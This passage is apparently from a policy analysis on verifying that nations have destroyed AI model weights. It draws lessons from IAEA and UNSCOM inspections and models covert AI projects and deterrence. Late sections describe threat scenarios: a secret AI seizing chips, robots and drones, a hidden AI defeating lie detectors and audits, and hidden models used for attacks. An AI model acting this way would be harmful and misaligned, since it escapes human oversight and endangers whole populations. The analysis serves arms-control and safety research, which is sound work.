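Inspectors reduced the gap substantially by going back through the records of particular production periods and shutdowns. In September 1993 the IAEA judged it "reasonable to conclude" that the balance was consistent. It had no records of the natural and depleted uranium used in experimental devices, and it still had to explain a discrepancy at a second plant, which made fuel for power stations. It did not formally conclude until 2010 that all of South Africa's nuclear material was in peaceful use or otherwise accounted for.

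### Iraq's unrecorded destruction

After the Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq in April 1991 to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. The IAEA handled the nuclear part, and a new UN Special Commission, UNSCOM, handled the rest. Inspectors had the right to go anywhere and question anyone. Kelley estimates that nuclear inspections took about 3,000 person-days in the field between 1991 and 1995. Iraq's first nuclear declaration was a few paragraphs long and left out everything the IAEA didn't already know about.

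In the summer of 1991 Iraq secretly destroyed many of its weapons. It blew up missiles and warheads, buried the remains in the desert and melted down other items. It also hid some missile-making tools. The Center for Nonproliferation Studies reproduces a 1997 letter in which Iraq said it had kept no written or visual records, because "it was not foreseen that Iraq needed to prove the destruction to anybody".

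This made a complete accounting impossible. Iraq also said that it had used more than half of its chemical weapons in the 1980s and that bombing had destroyed others in 1991. UNSCOM could not account for about 550 shells filled with mustard agent, 16,000 unfilled munitions and 4,000 tons of ingredients. Each figure was the amount Iraq had apparently acquired minus the amount whose fate could be established. People often misread these figures as estimates of a hidden stockpile.

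### What Hussein Kamel's defection brought out

In June 1995 UNSCOM told the Security Council that it had a good overall picture of Iraq's missile and chemical programmes. The remaining uncertainties did not look like an effort to hide weapons, according to *'Good overall picture' provided of military weapons capabilities*, a summary of its report. Seven weeks later, on 8 August, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law Hussein Kamel, who had run much of the weapons effort, arrived in Jordan.

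Iraq blamed Kamel for the concealment and, on 20 August, led inspectors to a large store of documents at a chicken farm near Baghdad. UNSCOM's *Chronology of Main Events* records that Iraq also withdrew its biological declaration and admitted to a far larger programme. Iraq had filled bombs and missile warheads with biological agents before the war, according to *Information on biological weapons programme reported hidden*. The documents led to further disclosures about the nerve agent VX and Iraq's work on a nuclear weapon. The nuclear papers alone ran to hundreds of thousands of pages, according to a report to the UN Security Council (1995).

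UNSCOM shares the credit with Kamel. According to The Trench's *Biological weapon monitoring in Iraq*, UNSCOM had already confronted Iraq with strong evidence of its biological work early in 1995. In July, before Kamel left, Iraq admitted making biological agents but denied putting them into weapons.

The defection also produced evidence in Iraq's favour. UNSCOM's *Note for the File* (1995) records a three-hour meeting in Amman on 22 August, at which Kamel did not dispute Iraq's claim that it had eliminated its chemical and biological weapons. His evidence suggested both that Iraq had lied about its past and that the weapons were gone, but the evidence of lying had much more influence on what followed. Kamel returned to Iraq in February 1996 and died within days.

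UNSCOM (1999) explained that it had to revise its earlier favourable findings because it had generally taken Iraq's declarations at face value. It now wanted documents or physical evidence. That was a sensible response to years of deception, but Iraq could not produce records it had never made.

### How missing proof became evidence of weapons

Inspectors left Iraq in December 1998. Early the next year, the IAEA reported no sign that Iraq still had meaningful amounts of weapons-usable nuclear material, while warning that it could not be absolutely certain. A UN panel concluded that Iraq had lost most of its banned programmes, according to the Arms Control Association.

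Inspections resumed in November 2002 under a new body, UNMOVIC, which compiled the unresolved questions from its predecessor's accounts and other material. UNMOVIC wanted evidence that Iraq had done nothing forbidden since 1998, as Iraq stated. The American and British governments went further and treated the unexplained quantities as a sign that Iraq still had weapons.

Some of the accusations were specific enough to check. The United States suspected that Iraq was buying aluminium tubes for machines that enrich uranium. Kelley reports that inspectors searched the records of Iraqi trading companies and found that the tubes matched the casings of an Italian rocket. Some suspicious magnets turned out to be for loudspeakers. Inspectors could not settle a claim that something was hidden at an unknown place. Kelley recalls that reports of enriched uranium buried in unspecified graveyards resurfaced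 for years as something inspectors had failed to investigate.

After the invasion began in March 2003, the Iraq Survey Group, a large American search effort, found no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons and no active nuclear programme. Troops later came across several thousand chemical munitions from before 1991, many of them corroded. Iraq's declaration was therefore still incomplete, but the hidden programmes used to justify the war did not exist.

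Kelley helped lead the nuclear inspections and is very critical of the US government, so his account is not neutral. He says that Iraq cooperated fully in its last months before the war, and he rejects the theory that Saddam left doubts about his weapons to deter enemies. Others find that theory persuasive. Either way, Iraq had no such weapons and failed to convince its accusers of this.

### The Soviet biological weapons programme

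The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975, but it did not provide for inspections. A member that suspected cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet Union helped launch the treaty, but in the 1970s it expanded its secret biological weapons programme through Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes and factories. Tens of thousands of people eventually worked in the programme.

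In April 1979 anthrax killed at least 66 people in the city of Sverdlovsk. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, an explanation that some American scientists found plausible. The United States suspected an accident at a military laboratory but could not prove it. Researchers who gained access to the city in the 1990s found that most victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

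The scale of the programme became clear only when insiders left. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in October 1989, 14 years after the treaty took effect. He described a large effort that included work on antibiotic-resistant plague. Britain and the United States pressed the Soviet leadership privately, and in January 1991 their experts visited four Biopreparat sites. Their hosts kept denying that the work was offensive. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged that the programme had existed. That same year Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy head, moved to the United States and gave a much fuller account.

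Alibek said he had believed the United States was running a secret programme too. He changed his mind in December 1991, when he visited American sites with a Soviet delegation. The United States had ended its offensive programme in 1969, but its denials had not convinced the people building Soviet weapons. A joint American, British and Russian statement in September 1992 promised visits to both countries' sites, but Russia never opened its main military biological laboratories. Nobody outside Russia has been able to confirm that it gave up everything.

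Defectors don't always tell the truth. An Iraqi engineer in Germany, code-named Curveball, described mobile biological weapons factories that did not exist, and the US Secretary of State presented the claim to the Security Council in February 2003. Pasechnik's and Kamel's defections were more useful, partly because they led to sites and documents that others could examine. A defector's report of a hidden copy of an AI model would be harder to check, because the owner could move the drive before inspectors arrived.

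### Records, cooperation, traces and time

| | South Africa | Iraq | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records | Extensive for enriched uranium, patchy for the weapons | Many hidden until 1995, none of the secret destruction | Never opened to foreign inspectors |
| Cooperation | Very good, within agreed limits | Poor until 1995, better at times afterwards | Denial until 1992, and military sites stayed closed |
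| Physical traces | Uranium, which inspectors can measure and balance | Strong for uranium, weaker for chemicals, weakest for microbes | Microbes, which anyone can regrow from a small sample |
| Time | Nearly two years to the main finding, 19 to the formal one | Over seven years, then under four months | A few short visits |

Iraq helps to separate these factors, because the same government dealt with inspectors in every field. The IAEA got a fairly complete picture of the nuclear programme and removed the known weapons-usable material. The accounting for the biological programme remained the worst of any field. Other things differed too, but much of the gap probably comes from what each programme made. Enriching uranium requires a large plant, and the quantities of material have to balance. Quantities of anthrax don't have to balance, because a laboratory can destroy tonnes of it, keep a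 vial and grow more. AI weights are even easier to reproduce.

South Africa's cooperation helped a great deal, but it would not have been enough without the old records. Even an eager government cannot supply figures that nobody wrote down, as Iraq found in 2003. Inspectors can also destroy evidence themselves, and Kelley regrets that they demolished Iraqi equipment and buildings before studying them. When inspectors later asked about one building, Iraqi officials replied that the inspectors must have known what it was, since they had blown it up.

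### Missing a cheat and condemning an honest state

Inspectors can clear a state that is cheating or condemn one that has complied. The world missed the Soviet programme for well over a decade, and UNSCOM came close to clearing Iraq's missile and chemical programmes two months before the chicken farm documents appeared. In 2003 the United States and its allies went to war over weapons programmes that Iraq no longer had.

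Cochran's figures for South Africa show how the two errors pull against each other. Suppose that inspectors accuse a state whenever the gap in its uranium-235 balance exceeds a fixed limit, that the standard error is 263 kilograms, and that a cheat has hidden 100 kilograms. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the results are:

| Limit for an accusation | Chance of accusing an honest state | Chance of missing the cheat |
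|---|---|---|
| 100 kg | 35% | 50% |
| 263 kg | 16% | 73% |
| 526 kg | 2% | 95% |

No limit works well here, but better measurement would reduce both errors. With a standard error of 25 kilograms and a limit of 50, the chance of each would be about 2%. So it mattered that the IAEA could go back to the operating records and separately estimate the plant's capacity.

The Iraqi accusation involved a different mistake, which was to treat a failure to prove innocence as a sign of guilt. Suppose that the chance of cheating is *q* before anyone asks for proof, that a cheat can never supply it, and that an honest state fails to supply it with probability *u*. After a failure, the chance of cheating becomes

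*q* / (*q* + (1 − *q*)*u*)

If *q* is 30% and *u* is 10%, the chance rises to 81%. Failing is strong evidence here because an honest state with good records would usually have passed. But if *u* is 95% because the state destroyed its weapons without keeping records, the chance rises only to 31%.

Weights fall into the second group, since even an honest power cannot prove that it has no other copy. A settlement should not treat the lack of proof as a violation. Accusations would need positive evidence, such as an undeclared data centre or a document showing that somebody made a copy. This standard would protect honest powers but let more cheats escape.

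Even evidence of a violation needs checking. Kelley reports that contaminated samples at the IAEA led inspectors to wrongly accuse Iraq of nuclear work. When inspectors later copied the hard drives of Iraqi trading companies, they made two identical copies and left one with Iraq under seal, so that comparing the two would reveal any tampering with the other. Inspectors could do the same with AI training records.

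### A production history for an AI model

Inspectors could reconstruct the history of an AI programme in much the same way as the IAEA reconstructed South Africa's uranium production.

| South African evidence | AI equivalent | What it could show |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium fed into the plant | Chip purchases and installation dates | The most computing the owner could have done |
| Electricity records | Data centre energy bills | When the chips were busy, and roughly how busy |
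| Operating logs | Training logs and job schedules | How much computing went into each model |
| Enriched uranium on hand | Declared weights | Whether the declared models match the logs |
| Depleted leftovers | Failed runs, experiments and ordinary use | How much computing remains to be explained |

The last row is likely to be the weak point again. If a company ran 100,000 H100s for two years at 40% of their top speed, they would perform about 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP. A 4% error in inspectors' estimate of the explained work would be 10^26 FLOP, enough to train an undeclared frontier model. Developers may have kept careful logs of their main runs and much worse ones of everything else, as South Africa did with its uranium.

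A good history could still put an upper limit on how many large models a power had trained in secret, which would be valuable because an undeclared model might be better than any on the list. But it could not do this for copies of a declared model. South Africa would have needed more feed, electricity and plant running time to make extra enriched uranium. Copying finished weights uses almost none of the resources these records measure, and backup logs would show only the copies that somebody recorded.

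Inspectors in Libya faced this problem with designs instead of materials. Libya handed over a set of nuclear weapon drawings from Pakistan after it gave up its programme in December 2003. Kelley, one of the two inspectors who examined them, writes that it is "impossible to answer" whether they were the only copies. This uncertainty was tolerable because Libya had not enriched any uranium itself. The United States removed the equipment Libya had bought for enrichment, and Libya's enriched reactor fuel went back to Russia. An AI settlement would similarly have to rely on controlling chips.

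The powers could at least avoid repeating Iraq's mistake. Before deleting anything, they should preserve their training, storage and purchase records and give each other hashes of them, so that nobody can rewrite them later without being detected. Neither should delete covered weights until inspectors have identified the files and matched them to the logs. Waiting leaves more time to make a secret copy, but a power that wanted one could have made it before the negotiations began. If a power deleted everything early, even in good faith, it might never be able to show what it had destroyed.

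## Whether one hidden copy would matter against a stronger joint successor

Inspectors cannot show that every copy of a model is gone, so a settlement has to work even if one copy survives. The harm that copy could do depends on how its owner uses it, and some uses need far more chips than others.

| Use | Chips needed | Time before it helps the owner |
|---|---|---|
| Storing it in case the settlement collapses | None until then | Unknown |
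| Running one copy for advice or a few attacks | Eight to a few dozen | Hours or days |
| Running many copies at once | Thousands to hundreds of thousands | Weeks or months |
| Improving it until it rivals the joint successor | Probably hundreds of thousands | Probably years |

### Storing or running an old model

A server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes of memory, enough for a trillion-weight model compressed to 500 gigabytes. Eight newer chips with 192 gigabytes each could hold the same model at one byte per weight. A hidden stock of 500,000 H100s could fill 62,500 eight-chip servers, each running its own copy and handling several tasks at once.

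Larger models would reduce that number. Nesov, who comments on AI hardware online, considered whether OpenAI and xAI had each trained a model with about 6 trillion weights by January 2026. If each copy of such a model needed a rack of 72 chips, 500,000 chips would run about 6,900 copies.

An owner who wanted only one copy might not need AI chips. Baker and colleagues calculate that 100 high-end gaming cards have as much computing power as 33 H100s. With 24 gigabytes of memory each, the cards would hold 2.4 terabytes, enough for a trillion-weight model without compression. Slow connections between the cards would delay the model's output, but that would hardly matter to someone who wanted a few private answers.

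A hidden copy's answers may be of little use if the joint successor gives both powers better ones. The old model would be most useful for requests the successor would refuse or report, such as requests for help planning an attack or evading the settlement.

A stored copy is valuable mainly for the head start it would give if the settlement collapsed. Its owner could load it the same day, while an honest rival would have to train a replacement. With plentiful chips, the computing might take only days, though preparing the data and testing the model would take longer. If the powers had scrapped most of their chips, the head start could last for years.

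Both governments might also seize the successor's weights if the settlement collapsed. The successor would be better than any old national model, which makes a stored copy less attractive as insurance. But the powers may design the successor so that neither can run it alone, for example by splitting the encryption keys between them. That would protect the settlement while it lasted, but also give each side more reason to keep an old model.

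### How quickly an old model falls behind

An old model loses value as the successor improves, even though the stored copy does not degrade. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) measures AI ability by time horizon, the length of software task, in human working time, that an AI can complete with a 50% success rate. The time horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. At that pace, a successor that started level with the old model could handle tasks about 380 times as long after five years, or about 20 times as long at half that pace.

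To keep up with the joint successor, the owner would have to improve the hidden model on hidden chips. In one branch of the AI Futures Project's scenario, a covert project has computing power equivalent to about 500,000 H100 chips. The world has the equivalent of about 200 million at the start of 2029 and uses roughly half of that for AI research. A covert stock of 500,000 is plausible, since Epoch AI's median estimate of past smuggling to China is somewhat larger.

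In its list of open research questions, the AI Futures Project gives a best guess that a tenfold cut in compute would make progress in AI research 6 times slower, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8. The cut applies equally to the chips used to run experiments, run automated researchers and train the final models.

The estimate comes from a model with two main equations:

d*E*/d*t* = *T* × *S*

(d*S*/d*t*)/*S* = *R*/*S*^*β*

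*E* is the AI's ability, measured as the training compute needed to produce it with today's methods. *T* is the training compute used per year, and *S* is how efficiently the software turns compute into ability. *R* is research effort, and *β* measures how quickly improvements become harder to find.

Suppose a project has *k* times less compute, and this reduces its research effort by a factor of *k*^*α*. Because it moves slowly, it has had more time to improve its software by the time it reaches any given level of ability. If its software is then *x* times as efficient as a faster project's was at that level, its training is slower by a factor of *k*/*x*, and its software research is slower by *k*^*α* × *x*^*β*. In the long run, ability and software efficiency grow at the same rate, so these two factors are equal. Solving for *x* gives

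slowdown = *k*^((*α* + *β*)/(1 + *β*))

If improvements soon become very hard to find, *β* is large and the slowdown is nearly as large as the cut in compute. If they stay easy to find, *β* is close to zero and the slowdown is only as large as the loss of research effort. A 6-fold slowdown from a 10-fold cut implies an exponent of about 0.78.

The simplest way to extend the estimate to larger cuts is to keep that exponent. The covert project in the scenario has 1/200 as much compute as open AI research, which gives a slowdown of 200^0.78, or about 60-fold. The 80% interval becomes 18-fold to 120-fold. The table applies the same calculation to other cases.

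| Hidden stock (H100e) | Open research it is compared with (H100e) | Ratio | Slowdown | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 100 million, all open research | 200 | 60-fold | 18 to 120 |
| 1.5 million | 100 million, all open research | 67 | 26-fold | 10 to 44 |
| 500,000 | 20 million, one company with a fifth of the total | 40 | 18-fold | 7 to 28 |
| 500,000 | 5 million, after the powers scrap most chips | 10 | 6-fold | 3.5 to 8 |

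The extrapolated 60-fold slowdown is probably too high. It treats open research as a single project, although competing companies repeat much of each other's work, so the comparison with one company may be fairer. It also assumes that the covert project makes all its own discoveries. A reader in the AI Futures Project's online discussion noticed that the scenario's covert branch seems to reach superintelligence around 2044. Without a deal, an open race would get there in 2031, about a year after the pause would have begun. That implies a slowdown of about 14-fold.

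Other errors would make the true slowdown larger. The 6-fold estimate holds both projects' chip stocks fixed, but the joint successor might keep getting new chips. The model also treats training as one continuous run, but a new design might require starting again, which would set back a small project much more than a large one. Nobody knows whether *α* stays constant over a 200-fold cut, since some experiments may be impossible below a certain size.

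### A less forgiving model for the covert project

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker's model gives a covert project even worse prospects. In it, the growth rate of the time horizon is proportional to the growth rate of compute:

growth of time horizon = *c* × growth of compute

If compute grows half as fast, ability does too. A hidden stock of chips that never grew would therefore support less and less progress, whatever its initial size. Such a stock would be hard to replenish. Scher and Thiergart think a secret chip supply chain would be very difficult to build, and *How to Catch a GPU* argues that if inspectors track every new chip, they need to search for hidden ones only when the agreement begins.

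Whitfill and colleagues tested one part of their model on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the training methods are nearly the same but the amount of compute varies. The relationship between compute and time horizon was close to a straight line on logarithmic scales. A single slope explained 91% of the variation within the families, or 95% after correcting for how efficiently each model had used its compute. They consider the evidence limited, partly because it comes from only two families.

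The model's main weakness here is that it treats experiments as the bottleneck in research and gives no weight to labour. This rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI researchers improve AI software faster and faster without extra chips. The people running a covert project that started with a very capable national system would be hoping for that outcome. The assumption becomes less reliable as AI does more of its own research, so an honest power should not take much comfort from this model.

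### How a small project could catch up

A much better algorithm could make chip counts misleading. One reader of the AI Futures Project's research list assumed that simulating a human brain takes about 10^15 operations a second, roughly what one H100 can do. On that assumption, 500,000 H100s would match the computing power of 500,000 brains, if anyone could write software as efficient as a brain. A member of the project replied that algorithms can spread to covert projects but chips cannot, which is why Plan A adds compute while holding back algorithmic progress. The reader then asked what would stop a secret project from rediscovering the banned algorithms.

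A covert project's only obstacle would probably be having fewer chips to test ideas on, though this may be a serious one. A participant in the AI Futures Project's discussion of *AI 2040* estimated that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on large amounts of compute. The organisation wants research into ways of favouring algorithms that work well only at large scale, because a covert project could learn about them without being able to use them. Nobody has yet shown how to steer research in that direction.

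A hidden project would also benefit from other people's discoveries. Plan A requires companies to publish their algorithms, so a covert team could use virtually all of them. A joint successor might not have such a rule, but engineers from both powers would work on it, and either government could ask its own engineers what they had learned.

A covert team could also use the successor like any other customer, save its answers and train the old model on them. The AI Futures Project lists better limits on the gains from this kind of distillation among its open problems. Stealing the successor's weights would help more, because the thief would no longer need its old model. In the project's scenario, development resumes in January 2030 only because both sides have become confident that they can prevent such theft.

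The rules of the settlement might also hold the successor back. Under Plan A, the two governments stop raising the limit in the mid-2030s, when AI is about as capable as the best human experts, according to Astral Codex Ten. They then spend years working on safety, during which the legal systems' lead over a hidden one stops growing. If the hidden model was one year of open research behind the limit and its team worked 18 times more slowly, it would catch up after 18 years, or after nine if leaked discoveries halved the remaining work. After that, it would be ahead of every legal system.

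This makes the length of the successor's lead important. The AI Futures Project mentions a "CERN for AI" as an alternative to Plan A that nobody has worked out in similar detail. An international project would work at the frontier, and all others would be kept substantially behind it. This resembles a joint successor, except that national projects would continue at a lower level. In both cases, how large the lead must be remains an open question.

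### Attacks that do not need the best AI

A weaker model can still do harm if attacking is easier than defending. Each break-in by the openly available model in Epoch AI's Firefox test cost only about $1,000, so even a small hidden stock could make many attempts. The successor could search the same software first and find more flaws, but if it found 99% of 1,000 serious flaws in a country's computer systems, ten would remain, and an attacker may need only one. Defenders would also need time to install each repair on every affected machine.

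The hidden model would be even more useful if the successor refused to take part in attacks. The successor could still defend both powers, but only the power that cheated would have an AI that would help plan an offensive. The honest power could not threaten to retaliate with an AI-planned attack of its own.

The AI Futures Project describes a similar problem with weapons designed by AI. If the United States and China agree not to build them, either one could gain an advantage by building some in secret. If they don't agree, they may start an arms race that could destroy both. The project has not settled which is worse. One compromise would be to let a joint successor study possible attacks, under the supervision of both powers, to prepare defences. Some of that work would be dangerous if it leaked.

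Public models can already find software flaws and would stay in circulation, so a hidden copy of a national system would add to this kind of threat only to the extent that it is better than they are.

### Whether scrapping chips makes a hidden stock more valuable

A hidden stock of 100,000 H100e is 0.05% of the scenario's 200 million. It would be 5% of what remained if the powers scrapped 99% of all chips, and half if they scrapped 99.9%. Dismantlement could therefore make a small amount of cheating much more worthwhile.

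One participant in the AI Futures Project's discussion imagined a scenario in which the economy has recovered from the loss of the chip industry by 2040, but negotiations over how to restart AI development safely are dragging on. Meanwhile, a covert project has made its software 10 to 100 times more efficient than in 2030. It is a few years from automating AI research, and nobody else has the chips to respond. Another participant estimated that rebuilding the chip industry and training frontier models again would take 10 to 20 years, and saw this delay as an advantage because it would give governments time to revive a failed agreement. But the delay would also leave an honest power defenceless for longer.

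The same participant was much less worried about covert projects and argued that abundant chips could make such projects more dangerous. Unless a hidden AI could build some extraordinary weapon in a basement, it would need factories, robots and many more chips to turn its intelligence into power. If these were scarce, other countries would easily notice the build-up and could bomb it. Under Plan A, the clusters, robots and drones would already exist. A secret AI that was smarter than the legal ones could plan how to move a few percent of the legal chips out of its rivals' reach, then take over the robots and drones.

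Large legal clusters also pose a risk if the settlement fails. The researcher Tom Davidson, in a criticism reported by the AI Futures Project, calls the extra chips that Plan A allows "dry tinder". The rules keep these chips out of the most dangerous research, but a government could quickly redirect them if the rules broke down.

Both sides of this argument seem right about different uses of a hidden copy. Scrapping chips helps a cheating power that wants to win a slow research race, because its share of the world's compute rises, but hurts one that plans to seize existing machines, because there are fewer to seize. The outcome of an attack on computer networks depends more on how many chips the defenders have left and how much software there is to protect.

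A settlement with a large joint successor would avoid the first danger but not the second. Chips that could run only the successor's weights would reduce that risk, because a cheat who seized them could not simply load an old model. Without such chips, the powers would have to rely on guards and a quick way to switch off each site. They would also have to decide who could order a shutdown, since a cheat could use the same switches against the successor.

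### How much detection deters a cheat

If, compared with honest compliance, undetected cheating gains a power *G* and discovery costs it *L*, a chance of detection *p* deters it on average when

*p* > *G*/(*G* + *L*)

Equivalently, a detection probability *p* deters any gain smaller than *L* × *p*/(1 − *p*). An 80% chance of detection deters gains of less than four times the loss, and a 99% chance deters gains of less than 99 times the loss.

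Several weak checks can add up to a strong one. Baker and colleagues give no overall detection rate for their six layers, but suppose for illustration that each has a 30% chance of catching a violation. If they fail independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.7^6 ≈ 88%

This would deter any gain up to about 7.5 times the loss.

A search that finds nothing should also reassure the other side. If it began with a 20% suspicion that its rival was cheating, its suspicion afterwards should be

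(0.2 × 0.12)/(0.2 × 0.12 + 0.8) ≈ 3%

Both results depend heavily on the layers failing independently, and a capable state would try to make them fail together. A small, loyal team could defeat all three layers that rely on people. Chips that the owner diverted before inspections began would carry no monitoring equipment and could escape all the technical layers at once.

Suppose that half of all cheats could evade every layer, and that each layer had a 60% chance of catching any of the others. Each layer would still catch 30% of cheats on average. The table shows how much less effective the six layers would be together.

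| How the layers fail | Overall chance of detection | Largest gain deterred | Suspicion after a clean search, starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 88% | 7.5 times the loss | 3% |
| Half of cheats evade every layer | 50% | About equal to the loss | 11% |
| Every layer misses the same cheats | 30% | 0.4 times the loss | 15% |

An agreement might therefore gain more from adding a different kind of check than from improving its existing ones. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests sting operations, in which investigators pretend to run a covert project and try to recruit researchers or rent chips. People approached by a real covert project would then have to wonder whether the offer was a trap. Stings should work fairly well against companies and private groups, but they would be much harder to carry out inside a rival state that was itself running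 the project.

Layers add false alarms as well as detections. If each of the six wrongly accuses an honest power 2% of the time, at least one will do so 11% of the time. When honest powers face a chance *f* of punishment, complying is less attractive, and the condition for deterrence becomes

*p* > (*G* + *fL*)/(*G* + *L*)

For a gain seven times the loss, the required chance of detection rises from 87.5% to 88.9%, just above what the six independent layers provide. The increase is larger for smaller gains, and when the gain equals the loss, the required chance rises from 50% to nearly 56%. Investigating an alarm before imposing a penalty would help, as long as the cheat could not use the delay to hide the evidence.

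### Why the use of the copy changes the chance of detection

The six layers' chances of detecting a hidden copy would depend heavily on how it was used. A copy stored on a drive in a safe uses no chips, so the three technical layers would miss it. If the other three each had an independent 5% chance of finding it, the combined chance would be 14%. That would deter a country from keeping the copy only if the gain from doing so was less than a sixth of the loss from being caught. A search that found nothing would lower the estimated probability of such a copy from 20% to only about 18%.

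Running a few copies is only slightly easier to detect. Baker and colleagues designed their layers for work on thousands of chips, and they warn that a small fraction of all AI compute may fall within the margin of error. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* notes that AI research is harder to detect than the activities past agreements restricted, because it needs relatively few chips and leaves little physical trace besides the chips and data centres.

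Inspectors also have to find the copy before it achieves its owner's aim. Suppose they have a 10% chance of finding a covert project in any year. If the project needs 18 years to rival the successor, they have an 85% chance of finding it in time. If the owner instead starts up the copy for a one-month attack, their chance of finding it during that month is less than 1%. This is a good reason to make improving the copy as slow as possible, but slower improvement would not help against an attack that uses the copy as it is.

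The yearly chance of discovering a slow covert project may rise, because verification methods should improve. The AI Futures Project expects that by 2040 lie detectors and better ways of auditing secret work would make the two governments very confident that no covert project exists. If those methods don't appear, or if a hidden AI learns to defeat them, the yearly chance of discovery could stay low or fall.

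### When no penalty is large enough

Rearranging the condition for deterrence shows how large a penalty has to be:

*L* > *G* × (1 − *p*)/*p*

| Chance of detection | Smallest loss that deters |
|---|---|
| 88% | 0.13 times the gain |
| 50% | Equal to the gain |
| 14% | 6 times the gain |
| 1% | 99 times the gain |

The threat of losing access to the joint successor might deter a power from keeping an old model for private advice. It might also deter a power that wants one as insurance but thinks a collapse is unlikely. But if a hidden system could let one power dominate the other, the gain would be enormous. The victim would have to threaten something like war, and a nuclear-armed cheat might doubt that the victim would follow through. If the largest credible loss is *L*, even an 88% chance of detection would not deter a power that expects to gain more than 7.5*L*.

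A strong hidden system could make cheating harder to deter by protecting its owner from punishment. If cheating is detected with probability *p*, punishment then succeeds with probability *s*, and the cheat otherwise keeps its gain, deterrence requires *p* × *s* to exceed *G*/(*G* + *L*), where *G* is the gain from cheating and *L* is the loss from punishment. With 88% detection and an even chance of successful punishment, the product is 44%, which deters cheating only when the gain is less than about 0.8 times the loss. The other side therefore has to be able to act before the hidden system is strong enough to interfere. *How to Catch a GPU* notes that its analysis stops at detection and does not specify a response that would deter violations.

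Sabotage may work better than a penalty against a large project. If other countries can destroy the hidden data centre once they find it, the owner loses its chips and the advantage they would have brought. Destroying one copy of the weights achieves much less because the owner may have another. That copy would still need chips to run on, though.

Fear can also undermine deterrence. A power that expects its rival to keep a hidden system does not value honest compliance highly, since it might face that system with nothing of its own. Its *G* is then larger and its *L* smaller, so it takes less to tempt it to cheat. Scher and colleagues make a similar point about inspections, arguing that without a credible threat of detection, each side may fear that the other will cheat.

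They also think everybody would lose a race to superintelligence. If governments believed this, they would see little gain in secretly building one, and even a modest chance of detection might deter them. A participant in the AI Futures Project's discussion objected that a power could still gain by secretly going slightly beyond the agreed limit. If both powers thought AI very dangerous, they would set a lower limit, and each would be tempted to exceed it. Another participant replied that countries sometimes keep their promises even when breaking them would pay. Neither argument fully applies to an old national model, which its owner has already run and may consider safe.

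The remaining approach is to reduce *G*. The parties could build most of the successor before dismantling anything, keep it well ahead of the old systems, and have it strengthen both sides' defences as early as possible. They could also guarantee each power continued access to it, so that neither felt the need for a private fallback. These steps might make a hidden copy not worth keeping for most purposes. They would help least against a quick attack with a model that was already capable enough, because such an attack needs few chips and gives inspectors almost no time to detect it.
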